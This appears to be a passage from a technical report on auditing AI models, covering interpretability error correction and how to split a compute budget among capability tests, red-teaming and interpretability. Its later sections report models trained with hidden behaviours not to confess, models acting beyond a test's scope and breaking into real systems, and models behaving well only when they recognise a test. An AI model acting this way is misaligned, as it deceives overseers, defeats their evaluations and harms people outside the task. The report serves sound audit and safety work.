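| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.81 |

Correcting with the top-ranked measurements nearly doubled the error on two of the three tasks. Across all three models, it increased the error in eight of nine settings. The largest estimates evidently have different errors from the rest. A simple random pilot worked about as well as the one drawn from eight groups, so random selection matters more than the grouping.

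These gains apply to errors that were already small. On a subset of the IOI prompts, plain attribution patching had a total error of 1.47% of the total effect. Verification lowered it to 1.29% and GUIDED-AP to 0.95%. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so an auditor who only wants a shortlist gains little from the correction. Rounding errors in the exact checks also matter for effects this small. Recalculating the reference effects with a more precise final step reduced the improvements on Gemma to between 10% and 23%.

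The best method therefore depends on the accuracy the audit needs. To get the average error on Gemma below 1% for IOI, verification alone needed 2,416 checks and took 16.4 seconds per layer, compared with 2.1 seconds for GUIDED-AP. For subject–verb agreement, verification alone needed 32 checks and took a third as long as GUIDED-AP. For factual completion, GUIDED-AP's error stopped falling at 1.2%, while verification alone got below 1% after 5,664 checks.

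GUIDED-AP doesn't solve false negatives. It adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate, so it can't identify a neuron that attribution patching missed. The pilot offers some protection because it is a random validation sample, but its 64 checks can show only that no more than about 4.6% of components have larger residuals than the largest one found. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, around 650 could still have larger residuals.

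### Learning errors from earlier prompts

A component's residual also tends to recur across prompts in the same task, so an auditor analysing many similar prompts can measure the residuals on a few and reuse what they learn. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 1,600 exact measurements across 50 calibration prompts for each model and task, then evaluated the results on 100 new prompts.

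The auditor can correct the estimate of each head's average effect over the new prompts by adding the head's average residual from the calibration prompts. This requires no further exact checks. The table compares the resulting error with that of uncorrected attribution patching.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | −75% | −79% |
| Subject–verb agreement | −19% | −25% |
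| IOI | +5% | +52% |

The improvements on subject–verb agreement could be due to chance, but the large ones on factual completion are clear. They came from correcting only 13% to 18% of the heads, which suggests that a few heads caused most of the error. Using the exact measurements directly as average effects, instead of to learn the residuals, gave 6 to 15 times as much error.

The 52% increase probably comes from how the researchers chose the calibration measurements. On each prompt they measured the heads with the largest estimates, so a head's residuals came mainly from prompts on which its estimate was unusually large. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average residual and is less than twice its size. If a head's true average residual is 0.02 but the selected prompts give 0.05, the correction turns an error of 0.02 into one of 0.03. An auditor can avoid this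 by choosing which heads to correct and then measuring each on randomly chosen prompts.

An alternative version supports this explanation. It uses the network's curvature to estimate residuals for every head on every calibration prompt. On IOI, it reduced the average error by 33% on Qwen3-8B and 8% on Qwen2.5-7B, though on factual completion the reduction was only 46% on both models.

Auditors can also use calibration data to choose which heads to check exactly on later prompts, based on the typical size of each head's residual, regardless of sign. If a head's residual is 0.1 on half the prompts and −0.1 on the other half, its average is zero and no fixed correction will help, but the head is a good candidate for exact checks. With 16 checks per prompt and 10,000 prompts, choosing heads this way cut the error on IOI by 12% on Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with using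 the same total budget to check the heads with the largest estimates.

Calibration is worthwhile only if it helps more than using the same compute for more exact checks on the prompts of interest. From measured compute use, Zhang and colleagues project that correcting averages breaks even after about 500 to 2,700 prompts, in the cases where it helps at all. Learning which heads to check breaks even after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts at 16 checks per prompt. At 100 prompts, verifying the largest estimates was better in every comparison. Most audits of a single behaviour would therefore do better with exact checks on each prompt, or with a pilot on each prompt, which needs no earlier data.

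### What exact patching leaves open

An exact effect is exact only for the prompt pair, metric and patching method used to compute it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) therefore treats every patching result as a claim about a stated distribution of prompts and interventions, with confidence bounds that stay valid even if sampling is adaptive or stops early.

Which components appear to matter can depend on the choice of prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for the circuit behind subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 prompts written from different templates. The circuits fell into two groups by template, with almost no overlap. They used a gradient-based method, so approximation error may explain some of the difference, but they cite similar results from another method. They argue that no audit could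 cover every phrasing, so a circuit found on one set of templates may not explain the model's behaviour on others.

Averaging over phrasings can hide an effect that appears on only a few of them. If a component has an effect of 0.6 on one phrasing in ten and none on the others, its average effect is 0.06. An auditor should look at the results for each phrasing before combining them, and include phrasings from the failures that led to the investigation.

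The result also depends on the metric. If a patch lowers the logits for "Tom" and "Ana" by the same amount, the logit difference doesn't change, even if a third name now has the highest logit. The direction of patching can also change the result. Patching an activation from the contrasting run into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary, and the reverse tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

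Such backups cause false negatives in exact patching too. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, a group of heads called name movers copies the right name to the output, and a group of backup heads takes over if the name movers fail. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found in *Slaying the Hydra* that patching the name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups, because the backups made up for most of the damage. When the researchers also held randomly chosen later components at their original values, so that those components couldn't compensate, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups. The original measurements correctly measured the effect of changing one group when everything after it can adapt, but an auditor might take them to mean that the name movers hardly matter.

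The compute needed to test combinations of heads quickly becomes too large. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, and backups can involve more than two heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead train a method called JuntaLearner to find sets of heads with large joint effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately, but on the smaller models it was two to eight times slower than exact patching. With one fixed configuration per model, its average scores over 15 combinations of model and task were only 0.00 to 0.01 higher than those of exact patching, on a scale where 1 is best. The name movers are a real example of backup, but on these tasks a ranking from single patches was usually about as useful as JuntaLearner's.

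The scoring method can also change which of two circuits an auditor ranks higher. In one example, one circuit recovered the model's behaviour with very few heads, while a second recovered nothing until it was larger and then overshot the original performance. The second circuit scored higher on a common summary score, 1.01 to 0.94, but the first scored higher, 0.76 to 0.59, on a score that gives more weight to small circuits.

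Finally, the result has to be relevant to the audit's question. Nearly all the tests here used short prompts and measured the model's preference for the next word. An auditor who wants to know why an agent conceals a mistake has to choose a contrasting situation and a metric that capture concealment. If the metric is the probability that the agent's report begins with "Done", exact patching will find the components that produce that word, and those components may have little to do with concealment.

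The auditor can test the suspected components directly by patching them all together on new prompts and checking whether the behaviour changes. However many components are in the set, this takes one forward pass per prompt for a next-word metric, or one complete run for longer behaviour. The auditor should also run the patched model on unrelated tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads found by one gradient-based method disrupted the target task about as much as removing those found by the best methods, on four of five tasks. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that on three of the five, removing these heads damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the target task. An auditor who had tested only the target task would have mistaken general-purpose heads for the source of the behaviour.

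## Dividing one budget across capability tests, red-teaming and interpretability

An audit that includes capability tests, red-teaming and interpretability has to divide its compute budget among them. A task success rate, a jailbreak rate and the effect of an attention head measure different things, so the error of their average isn't a useful thing to minimise. But any of them can change the audit's verdict, so the general rule is to use each additional unit of compute on the test where it most reduces the expected loss from a wrong verdict.

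### Spending where the verdict could change

Decision theorists call this reduction the value of information. Let d be the verdict, θ the true state of the model, L(d, θ) the loss from giving verdict d when the truth is θ, and x the results of the next batch of tests. The value of the batch is

$$V=\min_d \mathbb{E}\big[L(d,\theta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_d \mathbb{E}\big[L(d,\theta)\mid x\big]\Big].$$

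The first term is the expected loss from the best verdict on current evidence, and the second is the average expected loss after seeing the results. The auditor should buy the batch with the highest V per dollar. V is zero if no possible result would change the verdict, however much the batch improves precision.

Suppose an audit tests two dangerous capabilities. On the first, the model solves 20% of tasks with a standard error of 5 points, and the danger threshold is 50%. On the second, it solves 18% with a standard error of 3 points, and the threshold is 20%. If wrongly passing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as wrongly holding back a safe one, the auditor should hold the model back when the chance that it exceeds a threshold is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

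An auditor who cared only about precision would add runs to the first test, because its standard error is larger. Doubling those runs has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of changing the verdict. On the second test, the true rate has a 25% chance of being above the threshold, so the auditor would currently hold the model back. Doubling the runs has a 35% chance of bringing that figure below 9% and clearing the model. It lowers the expected loss from 0.75 to 0.53, where 1 is the cost of holding back a safe model. (These figures assume normally distributed errors and no other evidence about the model.)

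The auditor has to apply the rule to batches of runs, because a single run would rarely change the verdict and so would seem worthless. The 30-point gap on the first test is conclusive only if the runs reached the minimum informative budget.

The answer to one question in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was far from the relevant threshold, and the answer to another was close. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from the private version of the report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

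More compute might not have settled even the close question, because extra benchmark runs can't show which way of analysing the scores is right. METR later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

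### A worked example with $30,000

Before testing begins, the auditor doesn't know which areas will have results near a threshold. The auditor can still use Neyman's rule to divide the budget if each area has a weight that converts its errors into a common unit of loss. Each area's share of the budget is then proportional to the product of its weight, its standard deviation and the square root of its compute per check.

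Suppose a long agent run costs $25, a red-team attempt with a careful judge costs $1, and an activation patch costs $0.04, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.3 and 1.0 respectively. With equal weights, each area's share of the money is proportional to its standard deviation times the square root of its cost per run, attempt or patch. The products are 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2, so capability tests get 83% of the money, red-teaming gets 10% and interpretability gets 7%.

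| Area | Spending, equal weights | Checks | Standard error | Spending, red-teaming weight × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | $25,000 | 1,000 | 0.016 | $17,900 |
| Red-teaming | $3,000 | 3,000 | 0.005 | $10,700 |
| Interpretability | $2,000 | 50,000 | 0.004 | $1,400 |

At this allocation, an extra dollar spent in any area would reduce the total weighted variance by the same amount. Giving each area $10,000 instead would more than double that variance. Capability tests get most of the money because each run is expensive and its outcome uncertain, and they would still get most of it if all three areas mattered equally.

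Multiplying the red-teaming weight by five raises its share from 10% to about 36%. The weights are judgements, and no experiment can prove that this one should be 5 rather than 1. An auditor can choose them by asking which errors would be equally bad. If misstating the jailbreak rate by 1 point would do as much damage as misstating the capability score by 5 points, red-teaming should have five times the weight.

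The weights also have to account for units. The interpretability figure might be in logits, and if the auditor switched to tenths of a logit, the standard deviation would rise tenfold to 10. Unless the auditor also cut the weight tenfold, interpretability's share of the budget would jump from 7% to 42% with no change in the evidence. An auditor should therefore publish the weights, along with the splits that a few reasonable alternative weights would give.

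The unit costs should include the time staff spend reading results. If each red-team attempt also needed $3 of a reviewer's time, the equal-weight rule would raise red-teaming's share to 18%, but that share would pay for only about 1,360 attempts instead of 3,000.

### Evidence from models with planted behaviours

Comparisons of audit tools can make the weights less arbitrary. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

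| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | about 35% |
| The same, with a second model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Interpretability tools raised the average success rate on some models and lowered it on others. Five such tools raised it from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confession. They lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the tougher training against confession. No tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points for the hardest group.

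These results favour varied prompting over interpretability for discovering an unknown behaviour. They are weaker evidence about which approach better explains a failure that a red team has already confirmed. They don't show how to split a budget, because the tools used different amounts of compute. The 25,000-token limit didn't count tool output, and the most successful tools also ran a second model to write prompts.

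### Spending in stages

The auditor usually doesn't know the standard deviations or the quality of the approximations at the start, so they shouldn't commit the whole budget at once. A staged plan for the same $30,000 might look like this.

| Part of the budget | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | $3,000 | 40 long runs, 1,000 red-team attempts and 25,000 patches |
| Random validation sample | $4,500 | 120 long runs, 1,000 red-team checks and 12,500 patches |
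| Main allocation | $18,000 | Whatever the pilot shows to be most useful |
| Reserve | $4,500 | Surprises and results close to a threshold |

After the pilot, the auditor drops any approximation whose errors are too large for the compute it uses. A small pilot is enough to rule out a bad approximation, but not to confirm that the remaining ones are good. For example, if a judge is wrong on 5 of 50 pilot cases, its true error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

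The pilot should test the whole procedure, including whatever model or person will use the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that did well when tested on their own often failed to help the investigator. In two-thirds of the runs where a tool for continuing raw text was available, the investigator never used it.

If the pilot confirms the assumed standard deviations, an auditor using equal weights would divide the main allocation into $16,500 for capability tests, $1,100 for red-teaming and $400 for interpretability, including the money already spent on the pilot. If one result is near a threshold, the auditor should move money to the check that produced it.

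The validation sample covers cases that the approximate checks scored as failed, safe or unimportant. If it contains no errors, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the share of wrongly dismissed cases is below 2.5% for capability tests, 0.3% for red-teaming and 0.03% for interpretability. The auditor should reserve compute for this sample at the start and never use it for more searching. Most of the checks will find nothing, but the audit needs them to put a bound on its false negatives.

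An audit needs a reserve for unexpected findings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI was measuring how well Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. A budget for estimating a success rate wouldn't include money to investigate these actions. The $4,500 reserve would pay for 180 more runs at $25 each, enough to estimate a rate of about 21% with a standard error of 3 percentage points. If nothing unexpected happens, the auditor can spend the reserve on the result closest to its threshold.

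### Minimum spending in each area

Full optimisation allocates money based on the weights and pilot results, and can leave an area with almost nothing. A fixed minimum for each area protects the audit if the weights are wrong. If each area in the worked example had to get at least 15%, or $4,500, capability tests would get $21,000. With equal weights, this raises the total weighted variance by only 9%.

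If the red-teaming weight should have been five times as high, the original split has a weighted variance 73% above the best possible, compared with 37% for the split with minimums. Setting minimums therefore gives an auditor who is unsure of the weights substantial protection against getting them wrong, with a small loss of precision.

Minimums also help because different methods find different problems. One tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested was a set of transcripts from Petri, a program that tries out many scenarios on a model. The transcripts lowered the investigator's overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%, so an auditor who looked only at the average would drop them. But they increased detection of models that wrongly defer to users from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. Detection of models that withhold information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37 of 64 runs.

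If each investigation succeeded independently at these rates, two investigations by ordinary chat would find the deferring model 46% of the time and the animal-welfare model almost always. One investigation of each kind would find the deferring model 74% of the time and the animal-welfare model 97% of the time. The mixture is better for an auditor who doesn't know which problem to expect.

Guaranteed minimums can waste compute, however. In the two-threshold example, extra precision on the first capability had almost no value, and some interpretability tools made the investigator less successful. A sensible compromise is to guarantee each area a pilot and a validation sample, then optimise the rest of the budget. The guarantee should apply to the question rather than to a particular method, so that if attribution patching fails its pilot, for example, the auditor can use the interpretability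 budget for exact patches or for behavioural tests of the same suspected cause.

### What real audits have used

Published reports describe audit resources mostly in days, staff and tasks. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks and had ten business days of API access, which let it send the model prompts but not inspect its internals. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) again had ten days but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and added a small amount of its own testing.

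Some reviews involve no testing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and base it solely on the company's internal report.

METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating was much larger. According to Bot Mutiny, it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026, or about 28 weeks of one person's work, and included about 15 interviews. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Staff time and access to internal information were probably scarcer than compute for this kind of audit.

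Developers' internal searches can be far larger. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap while assembling transcripts to share with METR. A random sample of the 141,000 probably wouldn't have revealed the missing transcripts, because a validation sample can only find errors in the list it comes from.

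Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Even if 3,000 random checks of the unflagged transcripts had found nothing, the 95% upper bound on missed cases would be 0.1%, or about 470,000 transcripts. For events this rare, widening the search and improving the first scan matter more than tightening the bound.

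Neither METR nor AISI nor any major developer appears to have published how it split an audit's compute between capability tests, red-teaming and interpretability. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compares what developers disclose about their dangerous-capability tests, including flexible token limits in cyber evaluations. These details help readers judge a single test, but they don't show what the developer gave up to run it.

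### What the EU code requires

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give evaluators "adequate compute budgets" that allow for sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Evaluators must also have enough staff, engineering support, information and model access, which can include access to activations and to versions with the fewest safeguards. The same requirements cover independent external evaluators.

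The code doesn't specify how much compute to use or how to split it between kinds of test, but it gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. METR had ten days of API access, but the 20 days also cover designing the tests and analysing the results, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

The code also allows approximate checks. During development, companies can run "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, that don't have to meet the full standard. The results can then trigger a deeper assessment, which lets companies spend their budget in stages. A false negative in the light test can delay the full assessment, but the code still requires one before release.

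The code lets a developer skip external evaluation if its model is similar to one already accepted as safe. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the older one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The code calls for a wide safety margin to allow for measurement error. An auditor should also allow for bias in that margin, because a token cap could hide the newer model's advantage.

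### What more compute can't buy

An auditor with only API access can't patch activations or use importance sampling, however large the budget. The developer's internal information can matter too. METR's pre-release findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 came from API access and some information from Anthropic. In its summary, METR (2026) refers readers to its later assessment for a broader understanding based on "much more internal information".

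Even evidence that the auditor sees may not reach the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but readers can't check the reasoning.

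Disclosure can matter as much as a new measurement. Brinsa reports that the public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up below a factor of 2, while the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". An outside reader could not have learned from any number of benchmark runs that the company was less certain than it appeared.

A larger budget also doesn't help if the model recognises the tests. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and says the model doesn't always put that awareness into words, so reading its reasoning can't reliably reveal it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

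Suppose a model behaves harmfully on 1% of real occasions, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in them. The audit will measure a rate of 0.2%. With 100,000 attempts, the 95% interval is about 0.17% to 0.23%, which is narrow, but the true rate is five times the estimate. Random exact checks have the same bias because they come from the same recognisable tests. The auditor would do better to use the budget to make the tests harder to tell apart from real use, even if that leaves enough for only a tenth as many runs.
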